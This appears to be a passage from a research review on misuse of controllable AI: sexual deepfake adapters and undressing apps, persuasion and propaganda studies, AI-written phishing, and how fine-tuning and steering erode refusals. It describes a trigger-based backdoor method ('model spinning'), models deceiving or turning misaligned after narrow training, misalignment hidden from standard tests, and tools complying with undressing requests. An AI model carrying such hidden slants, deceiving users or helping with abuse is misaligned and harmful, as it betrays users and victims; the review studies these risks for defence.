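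Labels are an unreliable guide to what an adapter depicts. Qiu and colleagues note that uploaders may omit or disguise this information, and that sites rely heavily on what uploaders tell them. All the counts so far share this weakness, and they also leave out adapters that people kept private or shared only in closed groups.

Removing an adapter from one site often leaves copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that sites had copied about 41% of the harmful models from one another, and that about 12% were still available after a ban on their original site. On one day in April 2025, just after Civitai tightened its rules, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive with no published content policy. Wagner and Cetinic cite a journalist's investigation that reported that about 5,000 models of real people moved to Hugging Face after the later ban. Copies also remain on people's own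 computers.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models do what their creators advertise. They ran 170 customised models and 18 of the general models these build on, and had another model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their speciality, the customised models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the general models. Adding the trigger words that the creators recommend raised the score to 3.49. The difference is modest, partly because some of the general models could already produce harmful pictures. But the score doesn't measure likeness, the main thing an adapter of a private person adds.

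Some of this activity is organised business. One group of accounts offered 668 models across three sites and advertised custom work, with 914 completed commissions. *Monet* does not report how many of those commissions were for depictions of real people.

### Editing a single photo

Users of editing tools don't need to train a model. Many of these tools run on Hugging Face, which hosts about 1.5 million small apps called Spaces that let visitors try a model in their browser for free. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these tools for the research organisation AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design*.

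To look for safeguards, researchers took up to 100 of the most popular apps from each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these showed any check on the finished output, and none screened the user's prompt or photo. Hugging Face's own rules prohibit sexual content without the explicit consent of the people it depicts.

An app without filters may still be safe if the model inside it refuses, so Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested the nine leading models behind the site's image-editing apps. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress the person. Seven complied without any jailbreak, so a user would have needed no special skill. One request per model is too few to estimate how often any of them would comply, and the two that did not might have responded differently to another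 wording.

The third part measured demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing apps on the site, with nothing to suggest a sexual purpose, and recorded what visitors asked for. The apps generated nothing and returned an error message every time. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which a vision-language model then sorted:

- 73% were sexual, or about 790 requests.
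- 83% of the sexual requests, about 655, asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded photo.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.

So about six in ten of all requests sought a sexual picture of someone in a photo. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the sexual share a lower bound because they had not advertised the apps for that purpose. This is doubtful because every request failed, and a visitor who reworded a failed request would be counted again each time, since the researchers deliberately stored nothing that could identify users. If people with sexual requests tried more often than people who wanted to remove a background, then fewer than 73% of visitors wanted sexual images. People refused by the large commercial services may also be overrepresented on a site like this one.

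Bouchaud and Semenzin also could not tell how many of the photos showed real people and how many were AI-generated, so some of the 655 requests may have had no victim. The experiment is still the most direct evidence of what people try to do with editing tools, because it recorded actual requests, whereas researchers studying adapters had to infer intentions from labels. A 5 August 2026 update to the project page of AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. The prototype found apps on the site that could.

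Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, as others had done with open-weight models and loosely run apps. Grok is a hosted service, so xAI controlled its safeguards. Weak safeguards on such a service let a very large audience make these images.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Videos have increased much faster. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and adds that they often included real and recognisable victims.

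These counts depend partly on where analysts looked and what the public reported to them, but changes in searching and reporting alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,440.

AI-generated material is still a small part of all child sexual abuse material. Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse images of every kind in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that year. The units differ, since one report can cover many images, but AI-generated material is unlikely to make up more than about 3% of the total.

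The figures do not show which control method, if any, produced the images. An image is counted the same way whether it came from a plain prompt, an adapter or an edited photo. Editing tools clearly play some part. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes how "nudifying" apps once altered still photos and can now make sexual videos of anyone with a publicly available picture.

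Children's own reports give more direct evidence about real victims. Report Remove, a service run by IWF and the helpline Childline, lets British under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake, about twice the rate in 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year. CADE Project cautions in *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. By the end of June, IWF had acted on 268 reports of confirmed abuse material that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board. These figures leave out children who don't know about an image or are too ashamed to report it.

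### Who the victims are

Whatever the researchers counted, most of the people depicted were women or girls:

| What was counted | Number | Share depicting women or girls |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked models of real people (Hawkins and colleagues) | 2,081 | 96% |
| Most downloaded celebrity models (Hawkins and colleagues) | 100 | 97% |
| Paid requests for real people (Ghosh and colleagues) | 323 | 89% |
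| Requests to sexualise a person in a photo (Bouchaud and Semenzin) | About 655 | 95% |
| AI-generated child abuse images, first half of 2026 (Pandey) | Up to 6,310 | 98% where age and gender were recorded |

The first three rows cover both sexual and non-sexual depictions. They could partly reflect a general preference among Civitai's users for generating women, including invented ones. Wagner and Cetinic found about six female figures for every male one in a sample of the site's pictures. Among the hand-checked models of real people, the ratio was about 27 to 1, so the general preference explains only part of the imbalance.

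Most of the people identified in the adapter studies were famous. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify everyone depicted by the flagged adapters. They took names from the file names and asked three language models who each person was, keeping an answer only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This identified 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

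This method could find only people whom a language model could identify, so it largely excluded private individuals. Other evidence shows that private individuals are also targets. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 "Celebrity" models with an Instagram tag, at least one of which depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. Wang and colleagues found 16 adapters depicting online content creators that, according to the adapters' makers, had been trained on the creators' own social-media posts.

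In the editing experiment the pattern was reversed, and recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. This makes sense because people who upload adapters usually want others to download them, and few strangers want pictures of somebody's classmate. A person who wants a fake nude of that classmate can use one photo from social media and has no reason to publish the tool. Public adapter sites therefore give a misleading impression of who is at risk, since abuse of private individuals mostly happens where researchers can't see it.

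Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of high school students in the United States had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Another survey found that 13% of teenagers in the United Kingdom had encountered a sexual deepfake. These figures don't measure how many teenagers appear in deepfakes, because several students may have heard about the same one, and an encounter can mean seeing a fake of a celebrity.

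Much less is known about what happens to the victims afterwards. The studies of adapters and editing tools did not interview the people depicted or trace a particular adapter to a particular picture and its consequences. Wagner and Cetinic, drawing on earlier research, write that the effects of a shared sexual deepfake can range from a minor nuisance to suicide or homicide, depending on the victim's circumstances and culture. They add that many of the lesser-known people on Civitai may not be able to afford to have such pictures taken down.

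## Has finer control over text led to more persuasion, propaganda or fraud?

Early warnings about controllable text mostly concerned public opinion. Li and colleagues warned of targeted disinformation when they introduced Diffusion-LM in 2022. A few months earlier, two security researchers at Cornell Tech had shown how to build a model that slants whatever it writes about a chosen subject. Since then, researchers have measured how far chatbots change people's opinions, what a propaganda site gained by adopting a language model, and how many people click on links in machine-written emails.

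### Slanted text on demand

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes a technique called model spinning. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a politician's name, and a slant, such as positive sentiment. The resulting model summarises most articles normally but gives a favourable summary of any article that mentions the politician. This can work because an article has many acceptable summaries, and the attacker only needs the model to produce ones with the chosen slant.

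To make a summariser favour a chosen politician or product, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attached a sentiment classifier to it during training. They penalised summaries that didn't match the article and, whenever a trigger such as the politician's or product's name appeared, summaries that the classifier didn't rate positive. Fine-tuning on biased text would be simpler, but nobody has written that text yet for a new politician or product.

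A classifier normally takes finished words as input, and a gradient can't pass back through the choice of a word. The researchers got around this with "pseudo-words". If the summariser gives "adequate" a probability of 0.7 and "excellent" 0.3, the pseudo-word is a blend of the two words' vectors in those proportions. The classifier can score the blend, and the gradient then shows that a higher probability for "excellent" would raise the score.

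In tests on text generation, summarisation and translation, spinning raised measures of slant by 20–30%, while the usual accuracy scores stayed about the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected misuse by propagandists, who could either post the slanted text themselves or get a spun model into other people's software. The software's owners would then spread the slant without knowing it. The paper proposes a way to detect spun models, but the tester has to supply a list of possible triggers.

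Someone who only wants slanted text to post can usually ask an ordinary language model for it, so they don't need a spun model. Hidden slant in a model that other people use is a separate threat.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of which controls change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with the model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

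| What the researchers changed | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt: use facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 points |
| Reward model choosing among candidate replies, open-weight Llama models | +2.32 points |
| Reward model choosing among candidate replies, commercial models | +0.63 points |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not statistically significant |
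| Personalisation | +0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 points |

The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points. Adding a request for facts and evidence, which anyone can do, made the models about 27% more persuasive than that. Some strategies that campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

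Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to get around the safeguards on commercial models. To train a reward model, though, they would first need opinion ratings from before and after tens of thousands of conversations, which few propagandists could collect.

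Personalisation, the kind of control that "targeted" disinformation depends on, barely increased persuasion. The researchers put participants' opinions and reasons into the prompt, and in other conditions trained the models on data that also included facts such as age, gender and political party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point. Richer personal data might work better, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect.

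The amount of information mattered more. Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, a prompt to use facts and evidence lowered the share from 78% to 62%. Using a reward model also lowered accuracy in the Llama models, by about 2 percentage points. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

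A later project separated the quality of the arguments from their quantity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people at persuasion, including 56 elite debaters who researched the issues beforehand and competed for cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. After the debaters had studied their own transcripts and practised against the AI, the gap was still 4.1 points.

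The chatbots had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6). So the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available.

In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so the effect isn't limited to survey answers. It is less clear how far the effect extends to everyday politics, because participants were paid and the average conversation in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes. Few people may want to argue with a chatbot about housing policy for that long. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

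### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Propagandists rarely reveal what tools they use. The operators of DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, did so by accident when they published articles that still contained notes from the language model. One article included a note that it favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats and Biden in a negative light.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used these slips to date the switch to 20 September 2023. Before then, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Afterwards, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers compared 22,889 articles from the months before and after the switch.

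The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, excluding a slow period just before the switch that would have exaggerated the increase. The articles did not become more persuasive. In a survey of 880 American adults, ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it both raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. An earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans, described by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found real propaganda and AI-written versions comparably persuasive, and Wack and colleagues see their own result as support for that finding.

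At DC Weekly, control over content probably contributed to the increase in volume. When the operators could only copy articles, they needed sources that already had the slant they wanted. A model that could translate and rewrite let them add the slant to almost any news story. The study can't separate this effect from that of faster production, because control and speed increased at the same time. The operators also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

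Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics widened, but their main measure doesn't show this well. It is the average of how evenly each article is spread over 28 topics, and it rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A site could score higher by mixing more topics within each article without covering any new ones. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real. The operators used the site to spread more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. More rewritten articles may have helped the false stories look credible, but the study did not test this.

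### What AI companies reported in 2026

Reports by AI companies show that propagandists still use language models, often for routine work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed expert institute in Israel with copied academic work on its website and an index that presented Russia favourably. The campaign seems to have reached a relatively small audience.

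OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added two more cases in October. One was an Iranian network that planted articles under the names of invented journalists. There were seven such journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). That is far fewer articles than DC Weekly could publish, but one in a real news outlet may matter more than hundreds on a fake one.

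The other was a Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for wrote much of the centre's published material themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, including creating fake leaked documents.

These reports can't show how common such operations are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations and scams among other harms, says that its cases are the most notable, not typical misuse. Companies also see only what people do with the models they host, so a propagandist who runs an open-weight model elsewhere has no account for them to ban.

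### A slant in the system prompt

A chatbot's operator can slant its answers to all users by changing its system prompt. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are the targets of organised killing. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the claim.

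According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed the chatbot to give "a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an xAI employee. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change, promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

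The Grok incident is good evidence that one edit, without any training, can change a public chatbot's political output, but it provides no evidence that the change persuaded anyone. Grok's answer to the baseball question was weak propaganda because it called the claim "highly debated".

People noticed because the topic appeared where it didn't belong. A spun model like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described would apply its slant only when the trigger appeared, and a carefully worded system prompt could do much the same. Publishing system prompts makes such a slant harder to hide, but only if the company uses the prompts it publishes. It doesn't reveal a slant trained into the weights.

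### Personalised phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over information such as passwords. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which used to take a person's time for every email.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and sent an email based on it. They tested it on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who expected marketing emails. The click rate was 54% for both the AI's emails and those written by human experts, 56% when a person could revise the AI's work, and 12% for an ordinary spam message. A June 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same rates.

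The tie with human experts is limited evidence that the AI is as skilled as they are, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's projects and colleagues. Each group also had about 25 people, so each of the higher rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment as part of a German university's security training. They sent emails to 7,741 employees, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not when. For 4,010 of these addresses, the researchers had found public information online. The other employees could only get generic emails, but so did about 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

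| Email | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by language models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 3.7% | about 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | about 4.9% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the second row because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered. The generic rates in the last column are averages over three groups with different amounts of public information.)

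The paper's main result is that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but people who had public information available about them were also more likely to click on generic emails. Among these people, the personalised emails had a click rate about 1.5 times that of the generic AI email and about twice that of the generic human-written one. These ratios are rough, since each generic rate comes from only about 300 people. The emails also differed in subject, as the generic ones were a survey invitation and a password reset.

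More information about a person did not make the emails work better. Among the third of recipients with the most detailed profiles, the personalised emails got 6.3% and the generic ones got 5.6% and 5.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles, so the emails included fewer specific details.

The researcher's own emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's, but each took seven minutes, so an hour of work produces about nine emails and two clicks. The automated system took 45 seconds and cost roughly three cents per email on one graphics processor, which works out to 80 emails and about eight clicks an hour. An attacker can add processors much more easily than skilled writers.

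The system ran on open-weight models, mostly with plain prompts. Smaller models often wrote badly structured emails, so Czybik and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on invented profiles and matching emails from GPT-4o. They don't report click rates without the adapter, so its effect on them is unknown.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written from increasing amounts of information about their jobs. When GPT-4o was given only the workplace, 32% said they would open the link. The share rose to 36% when it was also given the person's name and job title, stayed at 36% when their duties were added, and reached 43% when a coworker's name and a shared project were added as well.

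Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so these are not real click rates. They had also supplied the details themselves, whereas an attacker has to find them and may get them wrong. Mistakes made people suspicious. One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

Personalisation may help fraud more than political persuasion. Knowing someone's age and party does little to improve an argument about taxes, but a coworker's name can make a stranger's email look like ordinary office business.

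None of these experiments shows that fraud has increased. Francia and colleagues point out that industry reports count phishing in such different ways that they can't reliably show whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

### Which predictions have support

People can now produce slanted text on demand, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov predicted, but by a simpler method than they expected. At DC Weekly and in the Grok case, people changed the slant with instructions, without retraining a model. Neither case involved a hidden trigger in a model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has used one, because a good trigger would be hard to notice.

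The evidence for targeted disinformation is much weaker. In the largest experiments, tailoring political arguments to individuals made them little more persuasive, and the operations that companies exposed in 2026 relied mainly on false identities and a steady supply of content. The evidence for targeting is stronger in fraud, where personalised emails got more clicks at very low cost, though the headline figure overstates the advantage.

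## Can added control weaken a model's safety tuning?

Added control can weaken a model's safety tuning, often unintentionally. Developers test a particular set of weights under normal use to see whether the model refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning, adapters and activation steering change the model after those tests, so they can alter how often it refuses, even when the change is made for reasons unrelated to safety.

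*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people deliberately removed safety tuning at low cost and with little loss of other abilities. Accidental weakening is a different problem because a developer who doesn't expect it has no reason to test for it.

### Why refusal is easy to disturb

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights θ to make the answers in the new examples more likely. It minimises

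L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(answer | prompt)

If all the examples are about cooking, this formula doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse to help with a crime. The same weights handle both kinds of request, so an update that improves the recipes can reduce refusals without making L worse. If every example gives a helpful answer, the model may also learn to answer any request.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked inside a Llama model for the change. At the start of each answer to a harmful request, they compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words:

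m = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

Suppose the refusal word has a score of 12 and the compliance word has a score of 9. The refusal word is then about 20 times (e³) as likely as the compliance word. If fine-tuning raises the compliance score to 14 and leaves the refusal score at 12, the compliance word becomes about 7 times as likely as the refusal word. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning. The refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. They conclude that fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing what the model has learned about harmful requests.

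The damage was easy to repair, which supports this. Training on 100 harmless examples weakened refusal, but ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. Making the model begin its answer with an apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version. However, a model that has just apologised will probably refuse almost anything, and the multiple-choice tests that Guo and colleagues used to check the repaired models might miss new refusals of harmless requests.

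Another of their results is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin m. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores, so the copy was almost certain to restore the original scores no matter which layers were damaged.

### Harmless fine-tuning

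Guo and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and how well the models did on MMLU, the academic exam.

| Model and what was trained | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
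|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Extra safety training gave little protection when the later fine-tuning updated all the weights. A Llama model first trained on about 10,000 refusals complied with none of the harmful requests before the harmless fine-tuning, but with 59.6% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

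The Llama result partly reflects general damage to the model. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen result is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because 100 examples lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 5 points but raised its compliance with harmful requests by 56 points.

Adapters weakened safety tuning much less. Those trained on 100 examples slightly lowered harmful compliance, though the Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. People with limited hardware usually train adapters, so the adapter rows are closer to what they can expect.

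Training for a specific job can have the same effect. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The training hardly changed the model's score on a medical exam, which went from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on school mathematics also weakened refusal in two models, though less than harmful training data did.

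What the model learns seems to matter more than the act of training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two general collections of questions and answers, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. When they kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, most of the increase disappeared. They also repeated each training run with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed and on chance in generating the answers. A small difference between two methods can therefore be due to chance if each is trained only once.

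In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a later study also from the National Research Council of Canada, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data does not always reduce safety. They trained adapters for four small models on five harmless datasets and asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally declined during the first one or two passes through the data, then improved. By the end, the two models with about eight billion parameters were roughly as safe as before. The share of harmful answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

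After the same model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its answers labelled harmful rose sharply, to 48.7%. The training had taught it to answer with a single letter, and it often did so even when asked something unsafe. Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, labelled many of these meaningless replies harmful. An automatic judge can therefore mistake a broken model for an unsafe one. This error might also have inflated Guo and colleagues' Llama figures.

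The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Fraser and colleagues counted answers that fulfilled the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that Llama Guard considered harmful. Harmless advice given in answer to an unsafe question therefore counts as a failure only on the first measure. The choice of questions also matters, since after mathematics training Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

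Released medical models show no consistent change in safety either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven violated safety rules less often, and the average difference was not statistically significant. With only 14 pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate average effect, but the results suggest that specialising a model does not always cause a large drop in safety.

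### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

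Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. So neither fine-tuning nor the flawed code alone was the cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something broader from examples in which an assistant gives users unsafe code without warning them.

Later work reproduced the finding in several models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its deception score by 23.1 percentage points and its misalignment on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 19.5 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four models tested, including two very large Qwen models. That test used 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, which is enough to detect a change but covers few situations.

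The effect does not appear in every model or equally across questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after the same kind of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven across questions.

Mixing insecure code with examples of helpful, harmless behaviour in the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on such mixtures looked well aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt about coding made the situation resemble the training data. These answers became more common as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. A developer who tests a customised model only with everyday questions could therefore release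 it without noticing the misalignment.

### Steering towards an unrelated trait

Activation steering leaves the weights alone, but refusal also depends on the activations. In a simple picture, a model refuses when its activation h points far enough along some direction r. Adding the steering vector s at strength λ changes the component along r by

λ(r · s)

If s points partly against r, the model refuses less, whatever trait s was meant to produce.

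Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models on traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking. They then measured compliance with harmful requests, including ones worded to get around refusal:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering with corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
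| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The correction in the last column removes one direction from the steering vector. If r̂ is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

s* = s − (r̂ · s)r̂

For example, if s is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Li and Kasneci searched for the r̂ whose removal best restored refusal while keeping the intended effect and without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Removing one direction undid most or all of the damage, so the loss of safety was largely separable from the intended effect.

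Removing the best-known refusal direction from the steering vector helped much less, leaving compliance at 33.6%, 18.8% and 10.8% in the three models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, likewise found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not reliably predict its effect on refusal. So a developer can't conclude that a steering vector is safe just because it looks unrelated to that direction.

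Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most of these changes were modest, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but steering with random vectors had almost no effect. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that steering against hallucination also shifted political views, to the left in some cases and the right in others.

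Added control can also make a model too cautious. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steered models refused more harmless requests and also resisted harmful ones less. The effects on resistance to harmful requests were larger in larger models.

Steering sometimes makes a model safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a technique that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning does less to build it into the weights. On training data full of hallucinated answers, the strongest steering reduced harmful compliance from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination, which the steering was meant to prevent, remained common.

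Much of this gain probably came from offsetting damage done by the training data. Without steering, the Llama model complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucinated answers, but with only 8% after training on sycophantic ones, so the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal. With the sycophancy data, steering had small effects, and their direction varied across benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, which is a serious limitation given the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

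### PIC-LM, a model trained to repeat what it is given

Weaker safety was a side effect in these experiments, but with PIC-LM it follows partly from the model's purpose. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes fluent text from a list of claims without adding any of its own. In the stricter version of the task, the text must also include every claim on the list.

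They score the result by precision P, the share of claims in the text that the list supports, and recall R, the share of the list that appears in the text. The combined score is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the list has ten claims and the model writes nine, eight of which are on the list. Then P is 8/9, R is 8/10 and F₁ is about 0.84.

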